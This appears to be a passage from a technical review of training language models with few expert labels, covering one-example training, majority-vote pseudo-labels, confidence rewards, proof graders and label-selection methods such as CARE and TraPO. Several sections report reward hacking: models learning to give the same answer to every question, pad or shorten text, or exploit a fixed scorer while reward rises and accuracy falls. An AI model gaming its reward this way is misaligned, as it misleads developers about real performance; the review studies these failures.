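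Much of the improvement did not depend on the label. The untrained model often failed to put its final answer in the required box, or repeated itself until it ran out of space. When the researchers rewarded it only for using the box, training on the sail problem still raised its average to 29.2%. Checking the answer against the label added 5.8 points, compared with 7.2 points when training used 1,209 problems. One label therefore provided most of the benefit of 1,209, but that benefit was much smaller than the headline gains.

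The gains were also smaller for other models. Training on one problem raised Llama-3.2-3B's average score from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on 1,209 problems raised it to 19.8%. The gap between training on one problem and training on the full set was larger for a Qwen model that had already been trained on long reasoning traces.

Wang and colleagues' model kept improving on the tests long after it had mastered its training problem, which seems to conflict with the importance of saturation. A small bonus for varied output, which Wang and colleagues used and Rahman and colleagues did not, probably explains this. The bonus led the model to make occasional mistakes, which kept some advantages nonzero. Without it, improvement was limited after about step 150.

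### Ability that the model already has

Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model could already reason and that training on very few examples brings this ability out. One problem can teach almost no mathematics, so it is hard to see where else the improvement could come from. A prompt alone also brought out some of the ability. Placing the sail problem and a solution written by the model itself in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 22.4% to 37.4%, compared with 40.2% after training on the problem. The gap was wider for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which averaged 25.5% with the prompt and 35.0% after training. Some of the improvement may come from memorized test questions, given the evidence of contamination in Qwen models.

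Related results suggest that the effect can extend to other subjects. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on a single chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and training on a problem built to combine several subjects worked better.

If this interpretation is right, small sets will work worst in subjects that pretraining barely covers. Qwen did need more problems on the graph tasks, which are the best available test. The smaller models solved none of the graph problems in 16 attempts, so they would have had nothing to learn from with any number of labels. However, Rahman and colleagues judged how well pretraining covered each subject from what pretraining text usually contains, and the graph tasks also differ from mathematics in other ways.

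This pattern is awkward for developers because a model may need the most labels in fields where they are expensive. Contest mathematics is plentiful in pretraining text and its labels are cheap, but a specialised branch of science may have little text, few experts and expensive labels. The Llama experiment suggests spending on text and worked solutions first, though experts may have to write the solutions as well.

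New problems can still help a model that has stopped improving on old ones. *RLVE* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving with training on a strong, fixed set of problems. Training it on new problems from 400 programs, which also check the answers, raised its average score on six tests more than continued training on the old set did.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested repetition across a wider range of model sizes and ran every configuration three times. They kept the total amount of training fixed and replaced new mathematics problems with repeats. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did not significantly reduce performance, but the model overfitted at 100 repeats. This is hard to reconcile with Qwen's success after thousands of repeats. Larger models also learned more from the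 same number of problems, though the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. This supports Shlegeris's suggestion that developers of very capable models may need fewer labels.

### Which problems make up the set

The mix of difficulty can matter as much as the number of problems. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) at the data company Snorkel AI trained Qwen3-4B on three kinds of computer-generated problem. They had ten models attempt every problem and called it easy if at least two-thirds solved it. Mixed sets contained equal parts easy, medium and hard problems.

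| Training set | Counting | Graphs | Spatial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 29.4% | 26.1% |
| 100 easy | 21.9% | 33.3% | 49.9% |
| 100 mixed | 44.2% | 29.1% | 56.6% |
| 500 easy | 44.2% | 36.5% | 53.1% |
| 500 mixed | 35.5% | 34.0% | 55.7% |

In counting, training on 100 problems of mixed difficulty worked as well as training on 500 easy ones. The larger mixed set did worse, probably because every run had the same number of training steps and that run was still improving when it stopped. In the graph problems, easy sets did better because harder graphs needed longer answers, so the model ran out of space more often.

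The fivefold saving in counting comes from comparing two single runs. The counting and spatial tests had only 200 questions, so chance alone moves a score by about 3.5 points. Variation of that size can't explain the 22-point difference between training on 100 easy problems and on 100 mixed ones, but the run on easy problems became unstable partway through. Bauer and colleagues present the results as hypotheses for further work.

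### Labels spent on choosing the problems

Researchers usually measure how hard a problem is for a model by counting how many of the model's attempts match the label. They therefore need a label for every problem they consider, including those they reject. This costs nothing extra when the labels already exist, but a developer who has to buy them must also pay for labels on the rejected problems.

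In *LIMR*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 mathematics problems and recorded how the reward on each problem changed. They then trained a new copy on only the 1,389 problems whose reward curves were closest to the average curve. The new copy averaged 58.1% on three tests, compared with 57.0% for the model trained on the full set and 40.5% for the model before training. But identifying the 1,389 problems requires a full training run with all 8,523 labels.

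In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) advise developers with limited annotation budgets to label the problems their model usually fails. They trained on the hardest tenth of a set of 7,473 school mathematics problems. To find that tenth, they checked five attempts at every problem against its label.

| Study | Problems trained on | Labels used in choosing them |
|---|---|---|
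| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 1,209 |
| Rahman and colleagues (mathematics and science) | 8 | At least 2,048 |
| Bauer and colleagues (smallest sets) | 100 | More than 1,500 per task |
| Pikus and colleagues | 747 | 7,473 |
| Li and colleagues | 1,389 | 8,523 |

The rescued Llama model also belongs in this comparison. It learned from 8 problems only after it was fine-tuned on 43,500 reasoning traces with verified final answers.

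For a developer who must pay for labels, the relevant results are therefore those for randomly chosen problems. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on 1,389 random problems averaged 49.4% and gained just over half as much as with all 8,523. At the earlier illustrative price of $680 per label, the random set would cost about $945,000, compared with $5.8 million for the full set. Training on a random tenth of the problems did much better in Pikus and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, finishing between 1 and 5 points behind training on the hardest tenth. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 40.2% after training on 16 random problems, compared with 42.5% for 16 chosen ones and 42.8% for all 1,209.

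It is still unclear how much is lost by choosing training problems at random. Li and colleagues found a larger loss with 1,389 problems than Wang and colleagues found with 16, even though both started from the same model. The two studies used different tests and training methods, and Wang and colleagues reported each run at its best point.

Some kinds of selection need far fewer labels than the researchers used. Rahman and colleagues' filter is applied to each problem separately, so a developer could label random problems one at a time and stop after finding eight that the model sometimes solves. If half the problems qualify, this takes about 16 labels. But finding the hardest tenth requires labeling and ranking the whole pool, unless the developer can estimate difficulty before buying labels.

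Choosing the hardest problems also concentrates wrong labels, as it does in benchmarks. If 2% of the 7,473 labels were wrong and the model's answers never matched them, those problems could make up a fifth of the hardest tenth.

A developer also needs labels to test whether the training worked. Wang and colleagues picked the best checkpoint in each run by its test score, and a developer working in a new subject would need a labelled test to do the same. Even a 500-question test has a chance error of about two points, so a developer who trains on 8 expert labels may need several hundred more to measure the result.

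## Can a model's own answers replace expert labels?

A model's own answers can replace expert labels on a small set of problems, or for the first few hundred steps of training on a large one. With longer training on a large set, the answers usually become more consistent but less accurate. The method is also weakest on problems that the model usually gets wrong, which are the ones that need experts. For mathematical proofs, DeepSeek instead had experts grade a sample, then trained a model on their grades to take over the grading. The results were impressive, but this method still depends on expert judgement at the start.

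### A vote among the model's answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on test questions without using the answers. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, has four steps:

1. The model attempts a question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label, meaning a label that comes from a model instead of a person. It doesn't need more than half the votes.
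3. The program keeps 32 of the 64 rollouts and gives a reward of 1 to each one that matches the pseudo-label, and 0 to the rest.
4. GRPO updates the model as usual. When the question comes up again, the updated model's answers decide a new pseudo-label.

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each test. The table gives pass@1 before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
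|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one of these tests also improved its scores on the others. On MATH-500, it learned almost as fast from its own votes as from the true answers.

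The gains were much smaller on GPQA, the only science test of the four. Its multiple-choice format may be part of the reason. With only four options, the winning answer always has at least a quarter of the votes, so when that answer is wrong, many wrong responses are rewarded.

### Learning when most labels are wrong

At the start of the AIME run, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because the model's wrong answers were scattered. Suppose eight rollouts on the counting problem gave the wrong answer 300 twice and six other wrong answers once each. The pseudo-label would be 300, but the six other rollouts would get no reward, just as with the correct label, so six of the eight rewards would be right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". In the AIME run, the most common answer initially made up only 16.6% of the model's outputs, so even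 a wrong pseudo-label rewarded few rollouts.

The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because if one of the six had answered 400, it would have got no reward either, and the update would have discouraged that answer. Like any other active wrong label, a wrong pseudo-label makes Youden's J negative on its problem, however many lucky hits there are.

Scattered answers help mainly by making wrong pseudo-labels weaker than right ones. Let q be the share of rollouts that give the most common answer. A right rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) if the pseudo-label is right, and −√(q/(1 − q)) if it is wrong. When q is 16.6%, those are +2.24 and −0.45. With 37% of pseudo-labels right, the average is 0.37 × 2.24 − 0.63 × 0.45, or about +0.55. If L is the share of pseudo-labels that are right, the general formula is:

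average advantage of a right answer = (L − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

Right answers therefore gain on average if the share of pseudo-labels that are right exceeds the winning answer's share of the votes (q). If q were 60% instead, and 37% of pseudo-labels were still right, the average would be −0.47. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes the same q for every problem and counts each problem equally.

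### When the wrong answers agree

In the original counting example, 300 wins the vote over the right answer, 400, by three to two. Training then reinforces the shared mistake and discourages 400, just as it would if an annotator had supplied the label 300. Only three of the eight rewards are correct.

The next vote is then more likely to choose 300 again. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives how fast the winning answer's share grows when training penalizes drift from the previous policy. If the policy fully adapted to each vote before the next one, the odds of the winning answer would grow by a factor of e<sup>1/β</sup> per round, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β set to 1, the share of rollouts answering 300 would rise from 37.5% to 62%, 82% and 92% over three rounds, while the share answering 400 would fall from 25% to 3%.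 Real training takes only one step per vote, so the change is slower. The paper proves that if the winner never changes, the policy eventually gives that answer every time.

More votes don't help when the model favors a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors due to the luck of a small sample from errors due to the model's underlying preference. Extra votes reduce only the first kind. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, the majority of nine votes is right 27% of the time, and the majority of 65 votes only about 5% of the time. A strong wrong majority looks exactly like a strong right one, so the model's answers alone generally aren't enough to detect the problem.

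The majority answer is often wrong on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which it was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

Training can still reverse a narrow wrong majority, because the labels change with the model. If practice on other counting problems led the model to add back the overlap in one of the three mistaken rollouts, 400 would win the next vote three to two.

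### Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

Voting works only if a program can tell whether two answers are the same. Other methods reward the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to tokens as it writes. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) keeps GRPO but replaces the usual reward with "self-certainty", a measure of how far the model is from assigning every possible next token the same probability. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy, which means the model's predictions are concentrated on a few tokens.

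Confidence rewards can differ between two rollouts with the same answer. In the counting example, one high-confidence rollout that reaches 400 could receive more reward than three low-confidence rollouts that reach 300, so training could favor a correct answer even when it is in the minority. But a high-confidence wrong answer also receives more reward than a low-confidence correct one.

He and colleagues compared majority voting with four confidence rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-Math.

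| Reward | What earns more | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Matching the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Predictions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | High probability of the whole rollout | Very short answers |

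Simple arithmetic explains the last three rows. If every token has a probability of 99%, a 100-token rollout has a total probability of 37%, and a 200-token rollout has 13%. Rewarding total probability therefore favours short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that bias but favours padding, because adding 900 repeated, almost certain tokens to a 100-token answer cuts its average uncertainty by about 90% without improving the mathematics.

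*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* reports gains on mathematics and science tests for several model families, and finds that accuracy and confidence rose together during training. However, some of the largest gains are weak evidence of better reasoning, because the Qwen2.5-Math models often failed to follow the instructions at first and so started with scores at or near zero.

### What happens in longer runs

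In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested majority voting on three training sets with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, which were not in the training data. When trained on 12,000 problems from MATH or on 919 older AIME problems, the model reached about the same best accuracy with majority voting as with true labels.

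On DAPO-Math, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true labels, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then fell sharply. At 16 problems per step, the model had seen at most 9,600 of the 17,398 problems by the peak. Its best accuracy was about 75% of what training with true labels eventually reached. As accuracy fell, the training reward suddenly rose, because the model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. Every rollout then agreed with the majority and earned the full reward. Rahman and colleagues' model had similarly learned to answer 0 to everything. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training went beyond two passes through the data.

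He et al. varied four settings for each of their five rewards, which delayed the collapse, but nearly every run eventually got worse. With majority voting, runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data. More rollouts make each vote less dependent on luck, but they also push the model more strongly towards the majority answer. Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

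A developer without labels could easily mistake this for success, because the reward keeps rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of He and colleagues' runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward went up. In another team's experiment, rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose.

### When training stays stable

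The size of the training set strongly affects whether training collapses. He et al. trained with majority voting on random subsets of DAPO-Math for 600 steps each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set the model soon settles on one answer to each problem. All the advantages are then zero, so training stops by itself. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts disagree, so training continues, and giving the same answer to every problem becomes the easiest way to earn the reward. This would explain why Zuo and colleagues saw lasting gains on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions.

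The starting model also matters. He et al. trained seven models under deliberately harsh settings and counted the steps before fewer than 1% of each model's rewards were correct. The counts ranged from 14 to 195, and the models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true labels. The test needs no labels and used less than a fifth as many tokens as the full training runs, so a developer could use it to choose a model before buying labels. The relationship is tentative, however, because it rests on only seven models.

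Larger models weren't more stable. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter model collapsed about 40 steps before a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. But Zuo and colleagues found that larger models gained more from voting on small test sets. Both results can be true, because a larger model may start with better votes and also learn to exploit the reward faster.

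Several changes can delay or prevent the collapse without any labels:

- Shafayat and colleagues took pseudo-labels from the original model's votes and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. Zuo and colleagues had considered the constant updating of labels essential to their method's success, but this result suggests that it isn't always worth the risk.
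- Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the third of DAPO-Math where the model's votes agreed most. Accuracy kept improving over three passes and came close to that of training on the whole set with true labels.
- *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses a second view of the data, or a reward that doesn't come directly from the current policy, so that the model can't raise its reward simply by agreeing with itself.
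- Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, added a bonus for rare answers. On MATH-500, this prevented collapse and raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1.

None of these changes identifies the right answer. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their model of training on one problem, a bonus that treats all answers alike can't change which answer is most common. The bonus can keep 400 among the rollouts, but it can't make 400 more common than 300. Fixed pseudo-labels keep whatever mistakes the original model made, and choosing the problems with the most agreement leaves out many of the hard ones.

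Keeping the source of the reward fixed doesn't always help, either. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the reward was self-certainty, a measure of a model's confidence. The policy learned to exploit a fixed copy of the model by about step 100, while a scorer that changed with the policy kept working for the full 150 steps. This is probably because a fixed confidence score can be high for any text that is predictable to the scoring model, whereas a fixed pseudo-label accepts only one answer per problem. In longer runs elsewhere, training with self-certainty collapsed even when the scorer changed with the policy.

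If the developer has a few labels, the simplest protection is to use them to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO-Math, about 174 problems, and used the true answers to find the best stopping point. Accuracy on the other tests was also close to its peak at that point.

### Experts who grade proofs

A proof has no short final answer to vote on. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, instead trained a model to grade proofs as experts do. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof and had a DeepSeek model write solutions. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

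The grader wrote an analysis of each proof and gave it a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, so it could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. To prevent this, experts also scored a set of the grader's analyses, and those scores were used to train a second grader to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores.

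The first grader then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. As that model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the grader needed new labels on harder proofs. At first, experts provided these with help from the grader's analyses. Later, DeepSeek automated the process:

1. The grader analyses each proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the second grader checks it several times, and the majority decides whether the fault is real.
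3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced the experts' labels. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of proofs or analyses that experts scored, or the total number of rounds, so readers can't work out how much expert labour the method saved. Shao and colleagues report good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgement in quality checks, but give no agreement rate.

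Repeated checking has much the same weakness as repeated voting. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of finding a flaw, 16 analyses will all miss it less than 3% of the time. But if the grader can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, every analysis will miss it, the proof will get a 1, and the next grader will learn from that label.

As graded by experts, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computing. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

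Work in 2026 also added checks that don't depend on agreement between answers. He et al. had Qwen3 models check their own solutions to a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The share of correct rewards dipped around step 200 as the policy tried to exploit the check, then recovered, while true accuracy kept rising. However, the check is simple arithmetic, and the smaller base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts.

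Gupta and Joshi describe a system that accepts a majority answer only if it can prove the answer in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40% on nine tests, compared with 35.56% after training with true labels. Another team used a checker so unreliable that only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were correct. Giving those answers extra weight in the vote improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but using the checker to discard answers made training worse.

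### Sharper answers or new ability?

The best argument that training on majority votes adds ability is that the trained model can be more accurate than the votes it learned from. In an appendix to He and colleagues' paper, a majority vote over 1,024 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time before training, while a single attempt was right 68.1% of the time after training. (The appendix names the test as AIME 2024, but the figures match Zuo and colleagues' results on AMC.) If training had only made the model give its original majority answer more consistently, its accuracy could not have passed 50.8%.

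But a model can beat its earlier majority vote without new mathematical ability, by learning to finish its answers. In Zuo and colleagues' breakdown of MATH-500 by difficulty, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got only 25.9% of the easiest problems right before training, compared with 36.3% of medium-difficulty problems. Lack of mathematical knowledge can't easily explain that. The model's attempts at the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many probably ran out of space before giving an answer. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy rose to 71.2%. The gain was 45 points on the easiest problems and only 17 on the hardest.

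Training can also improve a model's accuracy when the labels are wrong. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its original majority answer was nearly always wrong. After the first 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels were right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. Training probably made the model rely more on approaches that already worked on other problems, since it can't have learned the extra right answers from the labels.

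Results for individual problems also support the view that training sharpens existing tendencies. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial tendency to be right or wrong. On two of the other three, the model changed from wrong to right, and on the third it changed from right to wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a larger study of majority voting with three models. In the pooled results, the models lost 21.6% of the problems and gained only 0.7%, although pass@1 didn't fall.

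The evidence therefore suggests that self-labelling mostly brings out and strengthens abilities a model already has. This can help a lot in subjects where the model can do better than its first attempts show, but it doesn't replace an expert on problems where the answer the model is most likely to give is wrong.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a more likely case of added ability, because experts confirmed the final proofs and their judgements shaped the grader from the start. But Shao and colleagues report no experiment comparing training with and without the automatic labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from those labels rather than from the original expert scores or the extensive search.

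## How can a small number of expert labels be made to go further?

A small number of expert labels goes furthest when the developer gets them for problems where training on the model's own answer would teach it the wrong thing, and uses the model's answers only where they are probably right. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this principle to choose a fifth of the problems in each batch for labeling. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored one point lower than the same model trained on every label. Other methods repair faulty labels, adjust rewards for a known error rate, or add a cheap outside check, but several of them need information that a developer short of labels won't have.

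### Labelling what the model is unsure about

The traditional advice, from a field called active learning, is to label the examples the model is least sure about. *Learn More with Less* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of this advice by choosing a tenth of the 7,500 training problems in MATH before training a small Qwen model. None did noticeably better than choosing at random. Averaged over five runs, choosing by perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's own text is under the model, gave a score of 30.8%, compared with 31.0% for a random tenth and 33.2% for the full set.

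Yi and colleagues argue that problems on which the model is hesitant but right disrupt training, because they produce large, unstable updates. They had the model attempt each problem 64 times and measured the correlation between perplexity and correctness across those attempts. They kept the problems where the correlation was most negative, meaning the model was confident when right and hesitant when wrong. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% on MATH after training on the 30% of problems chosen this way, compared with 70.8% for a random 30% and 73.2% for all of them. A second version, which chose 30% of each batch during training, reached 72.9%.

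This reduces computing but not the number of labels needed. The correlation depends on which attempts were right, so the developer needs a label for every candidate, including the 70% that are then left out of training.

One of the comparison runs is more useful to someone buying labels, because it chose 30% of each batch by perplexity alone, which needs no labels. It scored 72.1% on MATH, compared with 68.2% for a random 30%. With DAPO-Math as the training set, choosing by perplexity gave 33.0%, choosing at random gave 27.1% and using the full set gave 34.0%. Uncertainty was therefore a good guide during training, although it had been a poor one before training, perhaps because the model's weak points change as it learns. However, the 30% is a share of each batch, not of the whole training set. Training on MATH drew 12,800 problems from a set of 7,500, so the 3,840 it kept could include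 as much as half the set.

Yi and colleagues also found that training Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest 30% of problems led to a score of 68.3%, lower than training on a random 30%. This conflicts with Pikus and colleagues' advice to label the problems that the model usually fails. They used easier school problems, so their hardest tenth probably contained more problems that the model sometimes solved.

### Putting a value on a label

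Wang and colleagues start from the harm a wrong pseudo-label would do. They compare the advantages that the rollouts would get under the true label with those they would get under the majority answer. In the counting problem from the first section, the majority answer is 300 and the right answer is 400:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage, label 400 | Advantage, pseudo-label 300 | Difference |
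|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | +1.73 | −0.77 | 2.51 |
| 300 | 3 | −0.58 | +1.29 | −1.87 |
| 401, 500, 600 | 3 | −0.58 | −0.77 | 0.20 |

The value of the label is the distance between the two lists of advantages. Squaring the difference for each of the eight rollouts, adding the squares and taking the square root gives 4.81. If the majority answer had already been right, the value would be 0. The maximum for eight rollouts is 5.66, which occurs when four give the right answer and the other four share a wrong one.

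The distance also indicates how far the wrong label would turn the update. If the rollouts' gradients were equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine of the angle between the two updates would be 1 − d²/2G, where d is the distance and G is the number of rollouts. In the example, the cosine is −0.45, so the pseudo-label would push the policy partly in the opposite direction to the correct update. For real gradients, Wang and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the cosine, and this limit falls as the distance grows.

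A developer can't calculate the distance without the true label, so the researchers trained two small neural networks to predict it. The inputs include the policy's internal state at the end of each rollout, the lengths of the rollouts and the spread of the votes. The first network estimates the chance that the majority answer is right. The second estimates how many of the remaining rollouts are right, because that number and the size of the majority determine the distance. With three votes for 300, the distance is 2.83 if no rollout is right, 4.55 if one is and 4.81 if two are. If the network gives these possibilities chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, the expected value of the label is 3.74.

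The resulting method, called CARE, divides each batch into three parts. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models the division was as follows:

- The 25% of problems with the most trustworthy majorities keep their pseudo-labels, and CARE scales down their advantages according to the estimated chance of error.
- Of the rest, the problems with the highest expected value get true labels, up to 20% of the batch.
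- CARE drops the remaining 55% from the update.

Each new label also helps to train the two networks.

The measure gives a label a value of 2.83 even when no rollout is right, although buying the label would only set every advantage to zero, which dropping the problem would do at no cost. The measure therefore combines the harm a label prevents with what the policy can learn from it. If a developer is willing to drop problems, only what the policy can learn is worth paying for.

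Wang and colleagues trained four models on DAPO-Math. The table gives their average scores on six mathematics tests. Every problem without a true label kept its majority answer, except with CARE.

| True labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 | 26.32 |
| Random 20% | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 | 26.23 |
| 20% with the highest true value | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 | 27.60 |
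| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 | 30.07 |
| All | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 | 30.06 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, CARE closed 88% of the performance gap between training with no labels and training with all of them. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it closed only 55%, leaving a gap of 4.1 points. The smallest model matched its performance with full labelling when the budget rose to 40%. On a set of logic puzzles, the same model scored 21.0% with CARE, 20.9% with all the labels and 3.6% with none.

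### When pseudo-labels cancel the benefit

Labelling a random fifth of the problems barely helped in these experiments. Even when Wang and colleagues used the true labels to find the most valuable problems (third row of the table), the result fell well short of CARE. The cause was the other four-fifths of each batch, where wrong majority answers, used as pseudo-labels, led to the same kind of collapse as training without any labels. When the researchers trained on the labelled fifth alone, every rival selection method did better than it had with pseudo-labels added.

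CARE beat most, but not all, of these smaller runs, so its advantage comes as much from training on fewer problems as from choosing them well. A developer who has labelled a fifth of a set should first try training on that fifth alone, and add pseudo-labels only if they improve the result.

In a further experiment, the researchers used true labels only to check which of a model's majority answers were right, then in effect trained it on those problems alone. Most of the models did about as well as they did when trained with every label, even though they never saw the problems on which their majority was wrong. This suggests that the labels are mainly useful for checking majority answers. If that holds more widely, experts could confirm or reject proposed answers, which may take less time than producing them.

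CARE may need labels for more than 20% of the problems, because the limit applies to each batch and training made two passes through the 17,398 problems, possibly choosing different ones each time. The number of distinct labels could therefore be from about 3,480 to 6,960. At the earlier illustrative price of $680 per label, these would cost $2.4 million to $4.7 million, compared with $11.8 million for the whole set.

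The labels must also arrive during training. Each step needs about 13 labels before the policy can update, and two passes take about 544 steps. The experiment used existing labels, but if experts needed a working day for each step, training would take more than two years. Buying labels in larger, less frequent rounds would reduce the delay, but it would mean acting on predictions about an older version of the policy.

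### Using labelled problems to judge unlabelled ones

A developer who can't consult experts during training can buy a random set of labels beforehand and use it to decide which pseudo-labels to trust. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, did this by comparing how learning progresses on the two kinds of problem:

1. The model trains on the labelled problems only, for eight passes in the main experiments. It also attempts the unlabelled ones, without learning from them.
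2. On each pass, a program records the share of rollouts that match the label or, for an unlabelled problem, the majority answer. The sequence of shares is the problem's trajectory.
3. The program compares each unlabelled trajectory with the average labelled one, using cosine similarity, which depends on the shape of a trajectory and not its height.
4. Training then includes the unlabelled problems that are among the most similar 10% or score above 0.4. Their trajectories join the average.

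The idea is that a model learning a problem properly should improve on it at about the same pace as on problems with known answers. In the researchers' tests, accuracy on the most similar tenth of the unlabelled problems was more than 40 points higher than on the least similar tenth. But the 0.4 threshold looks too low to exclude much. A problem whose share fell from 60% to 40% to 20% would still score 0.71 against an average that rose from 20% to 40% to 60%.

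The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 19.0% on six mathematics tests before training.

| Labelled problems | Unlabelled problems | Method | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45,000 | Best label-free method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 | None | Ordinary training | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | Best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 | None | Ordinary training | 43.1% |
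| 4,000 | 12,000 | TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 | None | Ordinary training | 45.5% |

Training with TraPO on 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems gave a result only half a point below ordinary training on 4,000 labelled problems, so the unlabelled problems helped almost as much as 3,000 more labelled ones would have. Simply mixing labelled and unlabelled problems, without TraPO, added at most 0.6 points.

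The last two rows are less impressive than they look. Yang and colleagues claim that 4,000 labels with TraPO beat 45,000 labels on every test, but in their own results the larger set scored higher on AIME 2024 and AMC. They also attribute part of the result to making more passes through a smaller set. Even without TraPO, the score with 4,000 labels was within 2.4 points of the score with 45,000, so there was little left to gain.

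TraPO also worked when the labels and the unlabelled problems came from different subjects. With 1,000 mathematics labels and 1,000 unlabelled problems from other fields, the model averaged 56.9% on three tests outside mathematics, compared with 57.8% when it had labels for all 2,000. That would suit a developer whose labels are mostly in mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B benefited less. Its mathematics score rose only from 17.1% to 20.7%, and it gained little from correct labels either. The researchers recommend the method mainly for models that already learn well from labelled problems, and they tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

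### Repairing labels during training

TraPO assumes that the labels a developer has are right. Online Label Refinement starts from a full set of labels, many of which may be wrong, and replaces the suspicious ones as the policy improves. Yang and colleagues tested it in their experiments on active and inactive wrong labels. After about five passes through the data, the majority answer takes the place of the label if two conditions hold:

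- The majority's share of the rollouts has been rising. A straight line fitted to the shares must climb by more than 0.05 per pass.
- The current majority answer is also the one that has won most often so far.

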